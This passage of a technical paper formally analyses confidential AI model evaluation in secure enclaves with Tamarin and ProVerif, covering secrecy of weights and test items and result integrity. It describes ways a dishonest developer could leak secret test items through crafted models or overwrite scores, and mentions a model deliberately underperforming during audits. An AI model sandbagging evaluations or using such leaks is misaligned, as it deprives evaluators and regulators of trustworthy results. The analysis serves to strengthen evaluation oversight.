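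File size is a worse case because the tools cannot detect the leak. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list the size of the weights and of the serving code as metadata that can be highly sensitive. Anyone who knows how many bits each weight takes can calculate the number of parameters from the file size. Real encryption roughly preserves length, but a symbolic ciphertext has no length, so a verifier would prove that the size stays secret even though it leaks. The modeller has to add the leak manually by making the developer's sending step also output `size(W)` in the clear. A secrecy claim for `size(W)` then correctly fails, and the proof of `secrecy_W` covers an attacker who knows the size. Xie and colleagues similarly use a query to document the disclosure of a credential that their host learns by design. Padding the file would hide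 its exact size. In the 2026 pilot the weights entered the enclave uncompressed, which mattered little because Google ran the machine, but an evaluator acting as host could have measured the traffic.

The last case is a deliberate leak of `h(W)`, which the signed result contains in the clear. `secrecy_W` still holds, because nobody can recover W from the hash or guess billions of weights. However, outsiders can compare hashes to tell whether two results came from the same weights or the developer has changed them. Anyone with a candidate weights file can also hash it and check for a match. This would expose a company that passed off an open-weight model as its own, although even slight fine-tuning would change the hash and prevent a match.

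Often the parties want the model to be recognizable. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) has the enclave sign the hash of the weights together with a nonce so that the parties, or a regulator, can check which model ran. A developer who objects can state a separate claim that the attacker never derives `h(W)`. The reference protocol violates this claim, but replacing the hash with a salted commitment to W fixes the problem. If the developer uses the same salt for every run, outsiders can no longer check whether a candidate file is the model, but they can still see that two results came from the same model. Using a new salt for each run hides that too, but a regulator who wants to know whether the same model passed both tests must then ask the developer for the salts.

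## Secrecy of the test items

The evaluator can use the developer's claim with the roles swapped. If the evaluator has sent T to an enclave and the attacker knows T, then the attacker obtained the vendor's key, the evaluator's key or the private key of a trusted enclave that received T. The exceptions don't include `RevealParty('D')`, because T needs protection from the developer above all. This claim is worth proving, but it is a much weaker guarantee for T than for W. A test item may be a sentence that any expert in the subject could have written, and an attacker who guesses an item and can confirm the guess has learned it.

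### Guessing and confirming

Reachability secrecy requires only that the attacker cannot build the secret from the messages. Kremer's *Models and Techniques for Symbolic Analysis of Security Protocols* gives the example of a protocol that picks a secret s and publishes `h(s)`. The protocol satisfies reachability secrecy because no equation reverses h, but anyone who suspects a particular value can hash it and compare the result with `h(s)`.

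Representing T differently in the model does not help. If T is a fresh name, the attacker can never guess it, so the claim holds even when the protocol publishes `h(T)`. The claim fails if T is a public constant, even for a protocol that sends nothing, because the attacker knows T from the start. Real test items fall between these cases, since an attacker may be able to list candidates that include the item without knowing which one the evaluator chose. ProVerif's manual, by Blanchet and colleagues, gives the extreme case of a boolean. The attacker knows both `true` and `false`, so neither value is secret, but the party's choice between them can be.

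### Two runs that differ only in T

Strong secrecy compares two runs of the protocol that are identical except that one uses the test set T1 and the other uses T2. T is strongly secret if no attacker can tell the runs apart, whatever T1 and T2 are. This is written `P(T1) ≈ P(T2)`, where P is the whole protocol. In Kremer's version the attacker picks T1 and T2, so it only has to decide which of them was used and doesn't have to guess their contents.

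The definition of "tell apart" uses a frame, which is the ordered list of messages the attacker has seen by the end of a run, labelled x1, x2 and so on. The attacker can test a frame by computing two terms from the frame's messages and public values, then checking whether they are equal. Two frames are statically equivalent if every such test gives the same result on both. Blanchet, Comon-Lundh and colleagues, in *Cryptographic protocols*, also require that any computation that succeeds on one frame, such as a decryption, succeeds on the other.

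One test is enough to break the equivalence if the protocol publishes a plain hash of the test items:

```
run 1:  x1 = h(T1)
run 2:  x1 = h(T2)
test:   h(T1) = x1        true in run 1, false in run 2
```

If the protocol publishes `com(T, s)` instead, the attacker needs the salt s to compute the left-hand side. Since s is a fresh name that never leaves the enclave and the evaluator, no test distinguishes the frames.

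Encryption can fail in the same way. Because pk(k) is public, anyone can compute `aenc(T1, pk(k))` and compare it with the ciphertext on the network. Kremer prevents this by including a random value in each encryption. The evaluator's message in the reference protocol already includes one, s, alongside T. If a modeller removed s, anyone who knew the evaluator's signature on `h(H)` could encrypt candidates for T and compare the results with the ciphertext. That attack would exist only in the formal model, because practical public-key encryption adds its own randomness.

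Static equivalence covers an attacker who only observes the messages. If the attacker also takes part in the protocol, the two runs must respond to everything it sends with the same visible actions, and their frames must stay statically equivalent throughout. Blanchet, Comon-Lundh and colleagues call this trace equivalence. Tamarin and ProVerif aim to prove observational equivalence, which is slightly stricter.

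### How Tamarin and ProVerif check it

In Tamarin, the modeller writes `diff(T1, T2)` in place of a single term. The tool reads the file as two models, one with T1 and one with T2, and adds a lemma called `Observational_equivalence`. To prove it, Tamarin checks that whenever a rule can run in one model, it can run in the other. The Tamarin Prover manual chapter gives an example with two fresh values, a and b. The protocol publishes a, then sends an encryption of either a or b. Tamarin proves that the attacker never learns b, but the equivalence fails because the attacker can encrypt a and check whether the ciphertexts match.

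ProVerif's `choice[T1, T2]` does the same job, using a method from *Automated verification of selected equivalences for security protocols* (Blanchet, Abadi and Fournet, 2007). The method runs both versions as a single process that gets stuck as soon as the two would behave differently. If no attacker can make it get stuck, the versions are equivalent.

ProVerif can fail to prove an equivalence that is true, because it requires both versions to take the same branch at every test, which is stricter than requiring them to look the same from outside. For example, an enclave might check whether T contains images and then behave identically either way. The attacker sees no difference, but the proof may fail because the branches differ. ProVerif therefore never declares an equivalence false. It reports that it cannot prove the equivalence and prints where the two versions diverge, and the user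 has to decide whether that is a real attack.

ProVerif also has two shorter notations. The query `noninterf T` checks strong secrecy for every value of T that the attacker can build, and adding `among` restricts it to a given list. `noninterf` usually runs much faster than `choice`, but it often produces false attacks when equations apply to the secret. T must be a private name declared at the top of the file. If T is created inside the protocol, the query is trivially true.

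The other notation, `weaksecret T`, makes a different comparison:

```
P | phase 1; out(c, T)   ≈   P | phase 1; new T'; out(c, T')
```

Here the protocol uses the same T on both sides. After the protocol finishes, the attacker receives either T or an unrelated value T'. If the attacker cannot tell which it received, it cannot confirm a guess. This matches a dictionary attack, in which the attacker first collects messages and then tries candidates offline.

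The lecture slides *Protocol analysis using ProVerif, 2nd part* illustrate the difference between `noninterf` and `weaksecret` with a protocol that encrypts two secrets, x and y, under one secret key without randomness. Equal secrets produce equal ciphertexts, so `noninterf x, y` fails. `weaksecret x` still holds, because an attacker who is given the correct x cannot encrypt it to compare it with the ciphertext. An evaluator who wants to hide whether two test sets share an item therefore needs more than `weaksecret`.

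| Notation | What differs between the two sides | When it suits T |
|---|---|---|
| `diff(T1, T2)` in Tamarin | Any terms the modeller marks | The model tracks the enclave's changing state |
| `choice[T1, T2]` in ProVerif | Any terms the modeller marks | Equations apply to T, or only some pairs of test sets should be compared |
| `noninterf T` in ProVerif | The value of T throughout the run | No equations apply to T |
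| `weaksecret T` in ProVerif | Only the guess handed over after the run | The worry is a dictionary attack |

An equivalence has no place for a list of exceptions. Tamarin does not let users write their own equivalence lemmas, so the modeller has to remove the excused compromises from the model itself with a restriction, which discards every trace that violates it:

```
restriction no_vendor_theft:
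  "All #i. RevealVendor() @ i ==> F"
```

`F` means "false", so no remaining trace contains a theft of the vendor's key. The evaluator's key and the trusted enclaves' keys need similar lines. The modeller gives the developer's secrets, kD and W, to the attacker at the start, because T has to stay secret from the developer. This model therefore cannot prove the secrecy of W, so the two parties' claims need separate files. ProVerif would require separate files anyway, because it rejects a file that combines `choice` with ordinary queries.

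### A pool of a million items

Suppose that a test item's plain hash is public and that the item comes from a pool of 2^20 (about a million) candidates, such as every combination of a few templates with lists of chemicals and quantities. An attacker who can reconstruct the pool can identify the item by hashing each candidate until one matches, which takes seconds on a laptop.

A random 128-bit salt expands the search to 2^20 × 2^128 = 2^148 combinations, which would take about 10^25 years at a trillion hashes per second. The salt must stay secret, because a public salt would leave this attacker with the same million hashes to compute. Password databases store salts next to the hashes, but those salts are meant to stop attackers from preparing one table for all users.

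Publishing a separate hash for each of 1,000 such items is no safer than publishing a hash of one item, because a single table of a million hashes identifies them all. If the evaluator instead publishes one hash over the whole list, there are 2^20,000 possible lists, far too many to search. Others can then use the hash only to confirm a complete copy of the list and to see when the evaluator uses the same list again.

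| Public value | What the attacker already has | Hashes needed to learn the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each item | The pool | 2^20 |
| One hash over 1,000 items | The pool | 2^20,000 |
| One hash over 1,000 items | The pool and 998 of the items | 2^40, about a trillion |
| One hash over 1,000 items | The pool and 999 of the items | 2^20 |
| One hash over 1,000 items | A suspected complete copy | 1 |
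| Commitment with a secret 128-bit salt | The pool and 999 of the items | 2^148 |

The rows with 998 and 999 known items describe realistic cases. If an evaluator replaces a few leaked questions in an old test set and publishes a new hash, an attacker who knows the other questions can use the hash to find the replacements.

Symbolic verifiers do not count candidates, so they treat a pool of a million like a pool of 2^20,000. `noninterf T` fails for any plain hash, even one over a long and unpredictable list, because the attacker in that definition holds both complete lists. `weaksecret` can separate some of the cases. Suppose T is a pair `(t1, t2)` and the protocol publishes `h((t1, t2))`. The query `weaksecret t2` holds because the attacker cannot test a guess for t2 without t1. It fails if the modeller makes t1 public, which corresponds to the attacker knowing 999 items out of 1,000. The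 query does not cover an attacker who guesses both items together. The definition by Blanchet, Comon-Lundh and colleagues allows several secrets at once, and the modeller can reproduce it in ProVerif by using `choice` to give the attacker either the real pair or a fresh one. The modeller still has to work out how many items an attacker could guess together, because the tool cannot calculate this.

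### Public digests

An evaluator can publish a digest, a short value that fixes T, to let readers see that two models took the same test. The digest also prevents the evaluator from quietly changing the items after seeing a result. Once the evaluator retires the test and releases it, anyone can check that it is the test that produced the old scores.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues aim both to keep audit data confidential and to publish audit digests, which they describe as plain hashes. They require a hash function that nobody can reverse, but this requirement protects only inputs that nobody can guess. Their prototype ran public benchmarks such as MMLU, so it had no secret items to protect. For a secret test set, a plain digest of the whole dataset would carry the risks in the table.

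A salted commitment preserves most of the benefits. The evaluator cannot change T afterwards, and it can prove what T was by releasing T and the salt s. Choosing between one salt and a new salt for each run involves the same tradeoff as for the weights. Reusing a salt lets readers see that two models took the same test, but it also lets the developer see when the evaluator changes the test. That may be harmless, or it may reveal that a leak has been discovered. The difference can be modelled as an equivalence between an evaluator who runs T1 twice and one who runs T1 and then T2. If the result reveals nothing, the equivalence holds with new salts and fails with a reused one.

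Evaluators who want to release items one at a time need a separate commitment and salt for each. If the items share a salt s, opening the first reveals s, and a million hashes are then enough to identify each of the others.

A plain digest lets an outsider check a suspected copy of the test without the evaluator's help, for example to find out whether a benchmark circulating online is the secret one. Keeping the test secret from attackers who can guess its contents means giving up this benefit, because they could use any digest that allows the check to confirm their guesses.

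### A result that depends on T

The reference protocol sends r unencrypted, and this alone breaks strong secrecy. The developer knows W and H, so it can compute the result for any candidate test set:

```
run 1:  x3 = eval(W, H, T1)
run 2:  x3 = eval(W, H, T2)
test:   eval(W, H, T1) = x3        true in run 1, false in run 2
```

The developer can check guesses of T against r, as with an unsalted hash. An outsider who lacks W cannot do this in the formal model, although a real outsider may learn something from a score if one candidate test is known to be much harder than another.

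How much leaks in practice depends on what r contains. If r is the number of correct answers out of 1,000, it has 1,001 possible values and reveals less than 10 bits. Of the 2^20,000 possible lists in the earlier example, about 2^19,990 on average remain for each score. If r contains the model's full answers, almost no other list is consistent with it. Strong secrecy fails in both cases, as it does for every published score, so a weaker secrecy claim is needed.

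One repair is to send r only to the evaluator. In PySyft, as Trask and colleagues describe it, the parties choose when they submit their code whether one or both of them will receive the result. The last message of the reference protocol becomes:

```
(5) enclave -> D,E  (m, h(W), h(H), com(T,s), nD, nE, aenc((r, u), pkE)), signed with k
```

Here pkE is an encryption key that the evaluator sends to the enclave together with T, and u is a fresh random value. Strong secrecy holds against the developer because of u, without which the developer could compute r for each candidate, encrypt it to pkE and compare the ciphertexts.

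With this repair, the developer cannot see how its own model performed, so it cannot dispute the score. The guarantee also ends when the evaluator publishes the score, because the developer can then run the test above. The repair therefore suits a government institute that keeps its findings private, but not a company that commissions an evaluation to show customers the result.

The other repair keeps r public and compares only test sets that give the same result. It comes from the study of electronic voting, where the outcome is public by design. Kremer goes through the failed definitions first. Demanding that the attacker never learn the value of a vote is hopeless, since everyone knows the candidates. Demanding that nobody can distinguish "A votes 0" from "A votes 1" fails too, because the published count changes. The definition that works has two honest voters swap votes:

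```
VA(0) | VB(1)   ≈   VA(1) | VB(0)
```

The count is the same on both sides, so any detectable difference between them must be a leak from the protocol itself. The definition is weaker, but it still rules out real attacks. Kremer notes that the voting system Helios failed it because of a replay attack, in which an attacker resubmits an honest voter's encrypted ballot and watches the effect on the count.

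A literal swap would achieve little for T. Swapping two items within a test set hides only their order, and the evaluator wants to hide the items. What carries over is the requirement that both sides produce the same outcome. A modeller can express it by building each test set from its content x and the score v that it will produce:

```
eval(W, H, tset(x, v)) = v
```

The claim then compares `tset(x1, v)` with `tset(x2, v)`, which have different contents but the same score. The reference protocol satisfies the claim, but a version that published `h(T)` would not. The claim therefore still rules out the leak through a plain hash while allowing the leak through the score.

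The secrecy goal does not limit what the score r reveals. ProVerif's manual notes that if A is the only voter, the outcome reveals A's vote. Similarly, r reveals the test set if only one test set could have produced it. The goal therefore gives strong protection when r is a count of correct answers, but almost none when r consists of the full answers.

The equation also relies on an unstated assumption that is unnecessary in voting, where everybody knows the counting rule before the vote. In an evaluation, the developer supplies W, which is half of the rule. It could therefore submit a model built to give different scores to two test sets that score the same on the model it sells.

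### A developer that attacks through its model

The `dump` harness, which returns the weights as the result, has a mirror image. Let `echo` be a model that repeats its prompt, used with a harness H that returns the model's answers:

```
eval(echo, H, T) = T
```

The evaluator checks the attestation report, approves the harness H and sends the test items T. A dishonest developer (`RevealParty('D')` in the formal model) submits `echo` in place of its real weights. The enclave runs the approved harness correctly and outputs T as the result. This breaks even the reachability claim for T, although the attacker has no key from the vendor, the enclave or the evaluator. The evaluator cannot prevent this by inspecting the submitted weights W, because W is secret.

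A harness that returns only a total score leaks a few bits per run, but one that reports pass or fail for each item leaks more. The developer can number the candidates in the pool and build a model that answers correctly only if the first binary digit of the item's number is 1. A run with this model reveals that digit for every item, and 20 runs with 20 such models, one for each digit, identify all the items. If the developer's inference code can remember earlier items, one run may be enough to identify some of them. The code can encode one item's number in 20 answers, so 1,000 answers would reveal 50 items.

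Sending r only to the evaluator stops all of these attacks, because `echo` then returns only what the evaluator already knows. This works only if the developer's code has no other way to get data out of the enclave. Inference code, unlike weights, is an ordinary program that can open a network connection.

If the developer will not show all of its inference code, the evaluator can rely on the allow-list of Trask and colleagues, which limits redacted code to functions that send nothing out of the enclave. They argue that even a proprietary model consists of calls to small functions that are not themselves secret. For example, redacted PyTorch code might hide which functions it calls and in what order, but every function it can call, such as tensor addition, is open source.

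The method works better for T than for W, because `dump` can leak W through the result without using the network. If only the evaluator receives the result, protecting T requires only that the hidden code send nothing out, which a program can check. The allow-list does not stop `echo`, which needs only ordinary arithmetic, so the evaluator needs both measures.

The 2026 pilot could not fully apply the allow-list because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite relied on Google's own implementations of some methods. The team judged that replacing them with open-source layers was too large an engineering task for the project. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect this code, and the enclave could not check it against the list either. Formally, the secrecy claim for AVERI's prompts needs `RevealParty('D')` as an exception, which a claim about T should leave out.

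Such restrictions are still needed when both parties have approved the code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) reports that PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier ran approved code inside the server's own process, without proper isolation and without checking for dangerous operations such as file access. Anything a reviewer overlooked could therefore run unrestricted. The pilot used a later version, from the 0.10 series, so the flaw is not evidence about the pilot. But it shows that a formal model should treat approved code as confined only if something in the system confines it.

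### The model's responses

The claims for T cover the prompts and the grading rule but not the model's answers, unless the modeller adds them. Answers often restate the question, and someone who reads a detailed reply about a particular toxin has a good idea of the prompt. The developer can also run its own model on every candidate prompt. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the developer looks for an exact match. If answers vary at random, it can use the weights to calculate how likely each candidate was to produce the observed answer. For a pool of 2^20 items, this takes about a million model runs, which is far more work than a million hashes but feasible for a company that serves models to the public.

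The responses must therefore be kept as secret as T from the developer and outsiders, but protecting T does not require hiding them from the evaluator. AVERI's run, which encrypted the outputs, followed this pattern. The developer loses little by letting the evaluator see the responses if the model is already on sale, because the evaluator could have collected answers through the ordinary interface. It gives away more with an unreleased model, so it may insist that grading take place inside the enclave.

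Grading outside the enclave can also expose the test items. Evaluators often use a second language model as a grader, and if that model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the prompts and answers in plain text. The enclave's security claims don't cover this, because the evaluator itself sends the data out. The evaluator could avoid this by running the grader on its own machines.

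Evaluators also like to print sample answers in their reports. Printing an answer compromises the secrecy of its test item, so the modeller should divide T into items the evaluator will publish and items it will not, and claim strong secrecy only for the unpublished items. Refusals are safer to print if the model uses one fixed sentence for all of them, because readers then learn only that the model refused. A refusal that gives reasons may reveal the topic of the prompt.

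## Result integrity as an agreement claim

Result integrity is the claim that, whenever a party accepts a result r, an enclave with the approved measurement computed r = eval(W, H, T), where W, H and T are the weights, harness and test items that the party expects. A developer violates this claim by changing a score from 62% to 91% as it leaves the enclave, or by inventing a score for a test that never ran.

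A claim of this kind is a correspondence, meaning that if a protocol executes some event, it must have executed certain other events before (Blanchet, 2008, *Automatic Verification of Correspondences for Security Protocols*). For a result, the later event is `Accept` and the earlier one is `Run`.

### Integrity, accuracy and effort

A result can have integrity and still be a poor measure of the model. Schnabl and colleagues measured 51.4% for the compressed Llama model, but the figure rises to 57.4% if the harness leaves out answers it could not parse. An enclave could correctly attest to either figure. The rule for unparsed answers belongs to H, as does any mistake in the grading code, while a wrong answer key belongs to T.

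Integrity also does not make the test sound. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to convince users that a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's behaviour, ran while the agent produced its response. The guardrail can still miss something harmful. Similarly, a benchmark for dangerous knowledge can run exactly as agreed but contain only easy questions.

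The model may also underperform on purpose, which Schnabl and colleagues mention as a reason to distrust audits. The enclave still computes eval(W, H, T) correctly and returns the low score that those weights produce. An honest mistake and a deliberate one produce the same events in the trace, so no correspondence property can distinguish them.

A smaller difficulty with the definition is that language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one model can get different scores on the same test. Schnabl and colleagues ran the compressed model in three machine set-ups, got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and attribute the differences to random sampling. `eval(W, H, T)` therefore has a single value only if H fixes the random seed. Otherwise the modeller should give `eval` a fresh random value as a fourth input. Integrity then means that r came from a particular run, and nobody can confirm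 it by repeating the test.

### Lowe's four levels

Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, arranged claims of this kind into four levels, each stronger than the one before. The Tamarin Prover manual has a template for each level in a protocol with two roles. When party a finishes, it records `Commit(a, b, t)`, which means that a believes it has completed the protocol with b on the data t. Its partner records `Running(b, a, t)`. Without its honesty condition, the template for the third level, non-injective agreement, is:

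```
Commit(a, b, t) @ i   ==>   Ex #j. Running(b, a, t) @ j
```

In the reference protocol, `Accept` corresponds to `Commit` and `Run` corresponds to `Running`. The enclave's public key pk(k) serves as its name. The data t consists of m, h(W), h(H), com(T,s), nD, nE and r. `Run` must label the step in which the enclave signs the result, because r does not exist before that step.

The easiest way to see what a level leaves open is to weaken the protocol until it reaches only that level.

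**Aliveness** requires only that b has taken part in the protocol at some time. If the final message carried no signature, aliveness would still hold, because the evaluator has checked the attestation report, which shows that the enclave booted. But a dishonest developer could withhold the weights and send the evaluator a made-up score of 91%.

**Weak agreement** also requires that b was running the protocol with a. Suppose the enclave signs a message that names the evaluator and confirms a completed run, but sends r alongside it, unsigned. If the enclave ran the test for the evaluator and the model scored 62%, an attacker on the network can still replace that number with 91%.

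**Non-injective agreement** adds that a and b agree on t. If t includes r, the attacker can no longer change the score. But a single `Running` event can match any number of `Commit` events. Suppose the protocol had no nonces and the evaluator used the same salt every time. A developer whose latest update cut the model's score from 91% to 62% could then answer a request for a new test with the old report and signed result.

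**Injective agreement** requires a separate run for each acceptance, so t has to contain a fresh value. A false result can then arise only inside the enclave. If nothing confines the developer's inference code, it can overwrite the score in memory just before the enclave signs it. The enclave then signs a false score of 91%, the evaluator accepts it, and all the fields match. Schnabl and colleagues run both the model and the audit code in a sandbox to prevent this.

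Agreement also permits some messages to arrive in the wrong order. Cremers, Mauw and de Vink (2006), in *Injective Synchronisation*, define a stricter property, synchronisation, in which every message arrives unaltered and only after its sender has sent it. Suppose the evaluator numbers its evaluations and uses the number as its nonce. The machine's operator can guess that the next number will be 17, obtain a genuine report containing 17 a month early, and spend the month attacking the waiting enclave. If the evaluation then goes ahead, one run still matches one acceptance with the same values, so injective agreement holds. Synchronisation fails because the enclave received 17 before the evaluator sent it.

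Wilson, Asplund and Johansson prove in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* that if a protocol has injective agreement and each session starts with a new, unpredictable value, such as a random nonce, the partner's matching step must come after that session starts.

### The evaluator's lemma

For the evaluator and the enclave, injective agreement becomes:

```
lemma integrity_E:
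  "All m pk1 w hH c nD nE r #i.
      Accept('E', m, pk1, w, hH, c, nD, nE, r) @ i
   ==> (Ex W H T s #j.
            Run('mOK', pk1, W, H, T, s, nD, nE, r) @ j  &  j < i
          & w = h(W)  &  hH = h(H)  &  c = com(T, s)
          & not (Ex #i2. Accept('E', m, pk1, w, hH, c, nD, nE, r) @ i2
                         & not (#i2 = #i)))
     | (Ex #x. RevealVendor() @ x)
     | (Ex #x. RevealEnclave('mOK', pk1) @ x)"
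```

If the evaluator accepts a result, the trusted software earlier produced that result in that enclave, on inputs that match the two hashes and the commitment. The evaluator also accepts it only once. Both guarantees hold unless an attacker has stolen the vendor's key or this enclave's key.

The agreement claim makes no exception for `RevealParty('D')`, because the developer has the most to gain from a false result. It also doesn't need an exception for `RevealParty('E')`, because someone who steals the evaluator's signing key still cannot sign as the enclave.

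The first line of the lemma needs the variables `w`, `hH` and `c`. If `h(W)` replaced `w`, for example, the lemma would cover only acceptances in which that field is the hash of something. The evaluator cannot check the field, so a faulty protocol might let it accept a random string there, and the lemma would not apply to that acceptance.

The uniqueness clause above counts only the evaluator's acceptances because two of the three roles, the developer and the evaluator, accept the same result. The manual's template forbids a second `Commit` by anyone on the same data, and it distinguishes roles by including their names in the data. `Accept` has no role names in its data, so copying the template's clause literally would make Tamarin report a violation in every successful run.

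Injective agreement is a goal for the parties that ordered the run, but the right goal for other readers is non-injective agreement. If a thousand people check the signatures on a published score, all thousand acceptances match the same run, so injective agreement is impossible for them.

The condition `j < i` is there for clarity. Wilson and colleagues show that leaving it out does not weaken the claim. The attacker can block all later messages, so any execution can stop immediately after an acceptance. If the matching `Run` were still to come, the shortened execution would contain an acceptance with no matching `Run`, violating the lemma.

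The same argument applies to the exceptions. A key theft after an acceptance cannot excuse that acceptance, so the lemma does not need the dates that forward secrecy required. But the cutoff is when each reader accepts, so a regulator who first checks a result in 2030 depends on keys that nobody has stolen by then.

### The right value and the right origin

`integrity_E` requires the accepted r to match the r in `Run`, but it does not mention `eval`. The enclave's rule in the model sets the r in `Run` to eval(W, H, T), so that half of result integrity is true by construction and Tamarin never tests it.

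Sabanic and colleagues state that half explicitly for Hacher, their system for running cloud functions. Their authenticity lemma is roughly:

```
UsrTrustRes(tm, zy, tr, in, res) @ i   ==>   compute(tm, zy, tr, in) = res
```

If a user trusts the result `res`, then `res` is what the expected software produces from the expected input. A modeller can add the corresponding condition, `r = eval(W, H, T)`, to `integrity_E`, provided the file defines no equations for `eval`. The equations for harnesses like `dump` must then stay in the secrecy files.

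The formula for Hacher restricts the value of the result but does not require any event in an enclave. If the attacker can apply `compute` itself, a correct value computed outside an enclave would satisfy the formula. The `integrity_E` lemma requires an enclave to have produced the result, which matters when sampling is random and no single value is correct.

The two conditions also give different results when the developer's code can overwrite the score. The modeller can represent this by adding a second version of the enclave's final rule, in which the attacker supplies `r` and `Run` records that value. `integrity_E` still holds, because the evaluator accepts exactly what the enclave signed, but it fails once the condition `r = eval(W, H, T)` is added. An evaluator who is unsure of the sandbox should include both this condition and the extra rule.

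### Three roles, several claims

Lowe's templates cover only two of the three roles in an evaluation. Cremers and colleagues point out that agreement in a protocol with more parties covers only the two it names, and they extend their own definition to cover all parties. A proof of `integrity_E` therefore does not establish whether the developer took part.

Payment cards are an example of what can go wrong. In *The EMV Standard*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020) modelled the card payment standard in Tamarin and found that a criminal can trick a shop's terminal into accepting an offline payment that the bank should later decline, after the criminal has left with the goods. The researchers did not test this on real terminals for ethical reasons.

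Mobile networks have the same structure. When a phone roams, the protocol connects the phone, the local network and the customer's home network. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018) used Lowe's levels to make the standard's informal requirements precise. *It Takes a Village* (2025) describes the most critical flaw that a Tamarin analysis of 5G found, which let an attacker make the home network bill one customer for another's usage. An evaluation service with a similar flaw could record one developer's score under another developer's name.

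Guttman (2003), in *Authentication Tests and Disjoint Encryption*, designed a purchase protocol for a customer, a merchant and a bank by stating the authentication goals for each of the six ordered pairs of parties. In confidential model evaluation, the goals for four of the six pairs concern what the developer and the evaluator can rely on when they accept a result.

| Who relies on whom | If this occurs | This must have occurred | Keys whose theft excuses a violation |
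|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator on enclave | `Accept('E', ...)` | `Run` with matching inputs, nonces and r | Vendor's, this enclave's |
| Developer on enclave | `Accept('D', ...)` | `Run` with matching inputs, nonces and r | Vendor's, this enclave's |
| Evaluator on developer | `Accept('E', ...)` | `DevSend` to this enclave, with w = h(W) and the same harness and nonces | Vendor's, developer's, and that of any trusted enclave that received the developer's approval |
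| Developer on evaluator | `Accept('D', ...)` | `EvalSend` to this enclave, with c = com(T,s) and the same harness and nonces | Vendor's, evaluator's, and that of any trusted enclave that received the evaluator's approval |

In the two remaining pairs, the enclave relies on the developer and on the evaluator, respectively. These pairs link the others, because the evaluator can rely on the developer only if the enclave refuses to run without the developer. The enclave enforces this by checking the developer's signature on h(H).

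That signature is why the last two rows list other enclaves. It covers the harness and nothing else, so an attacker who steals it from one enclave can use it in another:

1. The developer sends W and `sign(h(H), kD)` to a trusted enclave. The attacker steals that enclave's key and decrypts both.
2. The attacker boots a second trusted enclave and supplies a nonce in the developer's place. The evaluator checks the report, which is genuine, and sends T.
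3. The attacker sends the second enclave some useless weights W' with the stolen signature.
4. The enclave runs H on W' and signs a score of 12%. The evaluator accepts it as the developer's score.

Here `integrity_E` holds because the second enclave did compute 12% from W'. The trace contains no `DevSend` to the second enclave, so the evaluator's claim about the developer holds only because it includes an exception for the earlier theft. The developer can prevent the attack by signing h(W), h(H) and pk(k) together, so that its approval is valid for only one model in one enclave.

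The result r does not appear in either of the last two rows, since both parties send their material before r exists. The evaluator also cannot conclude that the developer has seen the result, because the attacker can deliver the evaluator's copy of the final message and block the developer's. Guttman likewise leaves this problem, known as fairness, out of the goals for the purchase protocol, in which participants also get their guarantees at different stages.

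### Agreeing on test items that one party cannot see

The developer never receives T, so no step of the developer's can record it in an event. The developer's lemma can contain only the commitment:

```
Accept('D', m, pk1, w, hH, c, nD, nE, r) @ i
   ==>  Ex W H T s #j.  Run('mOK', pk1, W, H, T, s, nD, nE, r) @ j
                        &  c = com(T, s)  &  ...
```

T appears only after the existential quantifier `Ex`, so the developer learns that some test set exists, that c fixes it and that the enclave used it. The developer does not learn whether T contains careful questions or questions with wrong answers marked as correct. For the developer to agree on T itself, the protocol would have to reveal T to it, which would break the evaluator's secrecy goal.

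The evaluator knows T and s, so unlike the other party, it can recompute com(T,s) and compare it with c. In the symbolic model, no other test set gives the same commitment, so for the evaluator, agreement on c means agreement on T. For the weights, the other party can make this check and the evaluator cannot.

Guttman's protocol has the same limit. The customer shares a card number with the bank but hides it from the merchant, and agreement among all three covers only the data they all share. A commitment improves on this by adding a stand-in for the secret to the shared data. If the evaluator later releases T and s, the developer's agreement extends to T.

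The parties may also fail to agree on each other's identities. Weak agreement and the levels above it require b to know that it is dealing with a. Wilson and colleagues observe that a device producing an attestation often does not know who requested it, so they define one-way versions of non-injective and injective agreement that drop this requirement. For attestation, they say that the one-way non-injective version prevents tampering with the measurements, and the injective version also prevents replays. For its attestation protocol, *PRA-TLS* (2026) defines a similar goal called "integrity of evidences" and checks it in Tamarin.

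One-way agreement is the right level for the first two rows of the table. The enclave's signed messages name neither party, but the evaluator knows the run was its own because it recognises its nonce and commitment. In Wilson and colleagues' example, a medical device answers one question about its state and the protocol ends. An evaluation result, however, goes on to other readers, who do not recognise the nonces and want to know whose model was evaluated.

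### Blame for a bad score and credit for a good one

An evaluator wants to hold a developer to a bad score, and a developer wants credit for a good one. *Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) shows that these goals, responsibility and credit, are different and that a protocol can achieve one without the other. A file server needs responsibility when it receives a request to delete a file, because it has to know whose authority is behind the request. Somebody who offers a prize for factoring a large number needs credit, because the prize should go to the person who sent in the factors.

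In one of Abadi's examples, A makes a temporary key pair, signs the public key with its permanent key and then signs its messages with the temporary private key. An attacker C intercepts the first message and signs A's temporary public key with C's own permanent key. If A's messages are entries in a contest, the organiser then credits A's winning entry to C. If they were requests to a file server, the attack would only get C blamed for them. The protocol assigns credit correctly if A also signs its own name with the temporary private key, which C does not have.

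A published evaluation result is open to the same attack. Suppose a developer publishes the report and the signed result for a model that scored 91%. Neither contains a name, so a rival can show both to a customer as its own. The developer could add its signature to the already signed result, but so could the rival. The added signature would show that the signer takes responsibility for the result, but not that the signer deserves credit for it.

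To credit a result to a developer, the enclave should sign the developer's name alongside h(W), taking the name from the approval that arrives in the same ciphertext as W. A rival would then have to send W to get its own name signed, and `secrecy_W` implies that it cannot. The signed message proves that the named developer had the weights, but not that it trained them. For example, a company that downloads an open-weight model can put its own name next to that model's score.

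Responsibility fails for another reason, which is that the evaluator cannot prove to a third party that the developer took part. Suppose the model scored 12% and the developer denies taking part. The evaluator has good reason to disbelieve the denial, because the trusted software runs nothing without the developer's approval. But a regulator sees only the enclave's signature, because the approval never left the enclave. Even if the enclave released the approval, the developer could claim that it had approved this harness for a different model.

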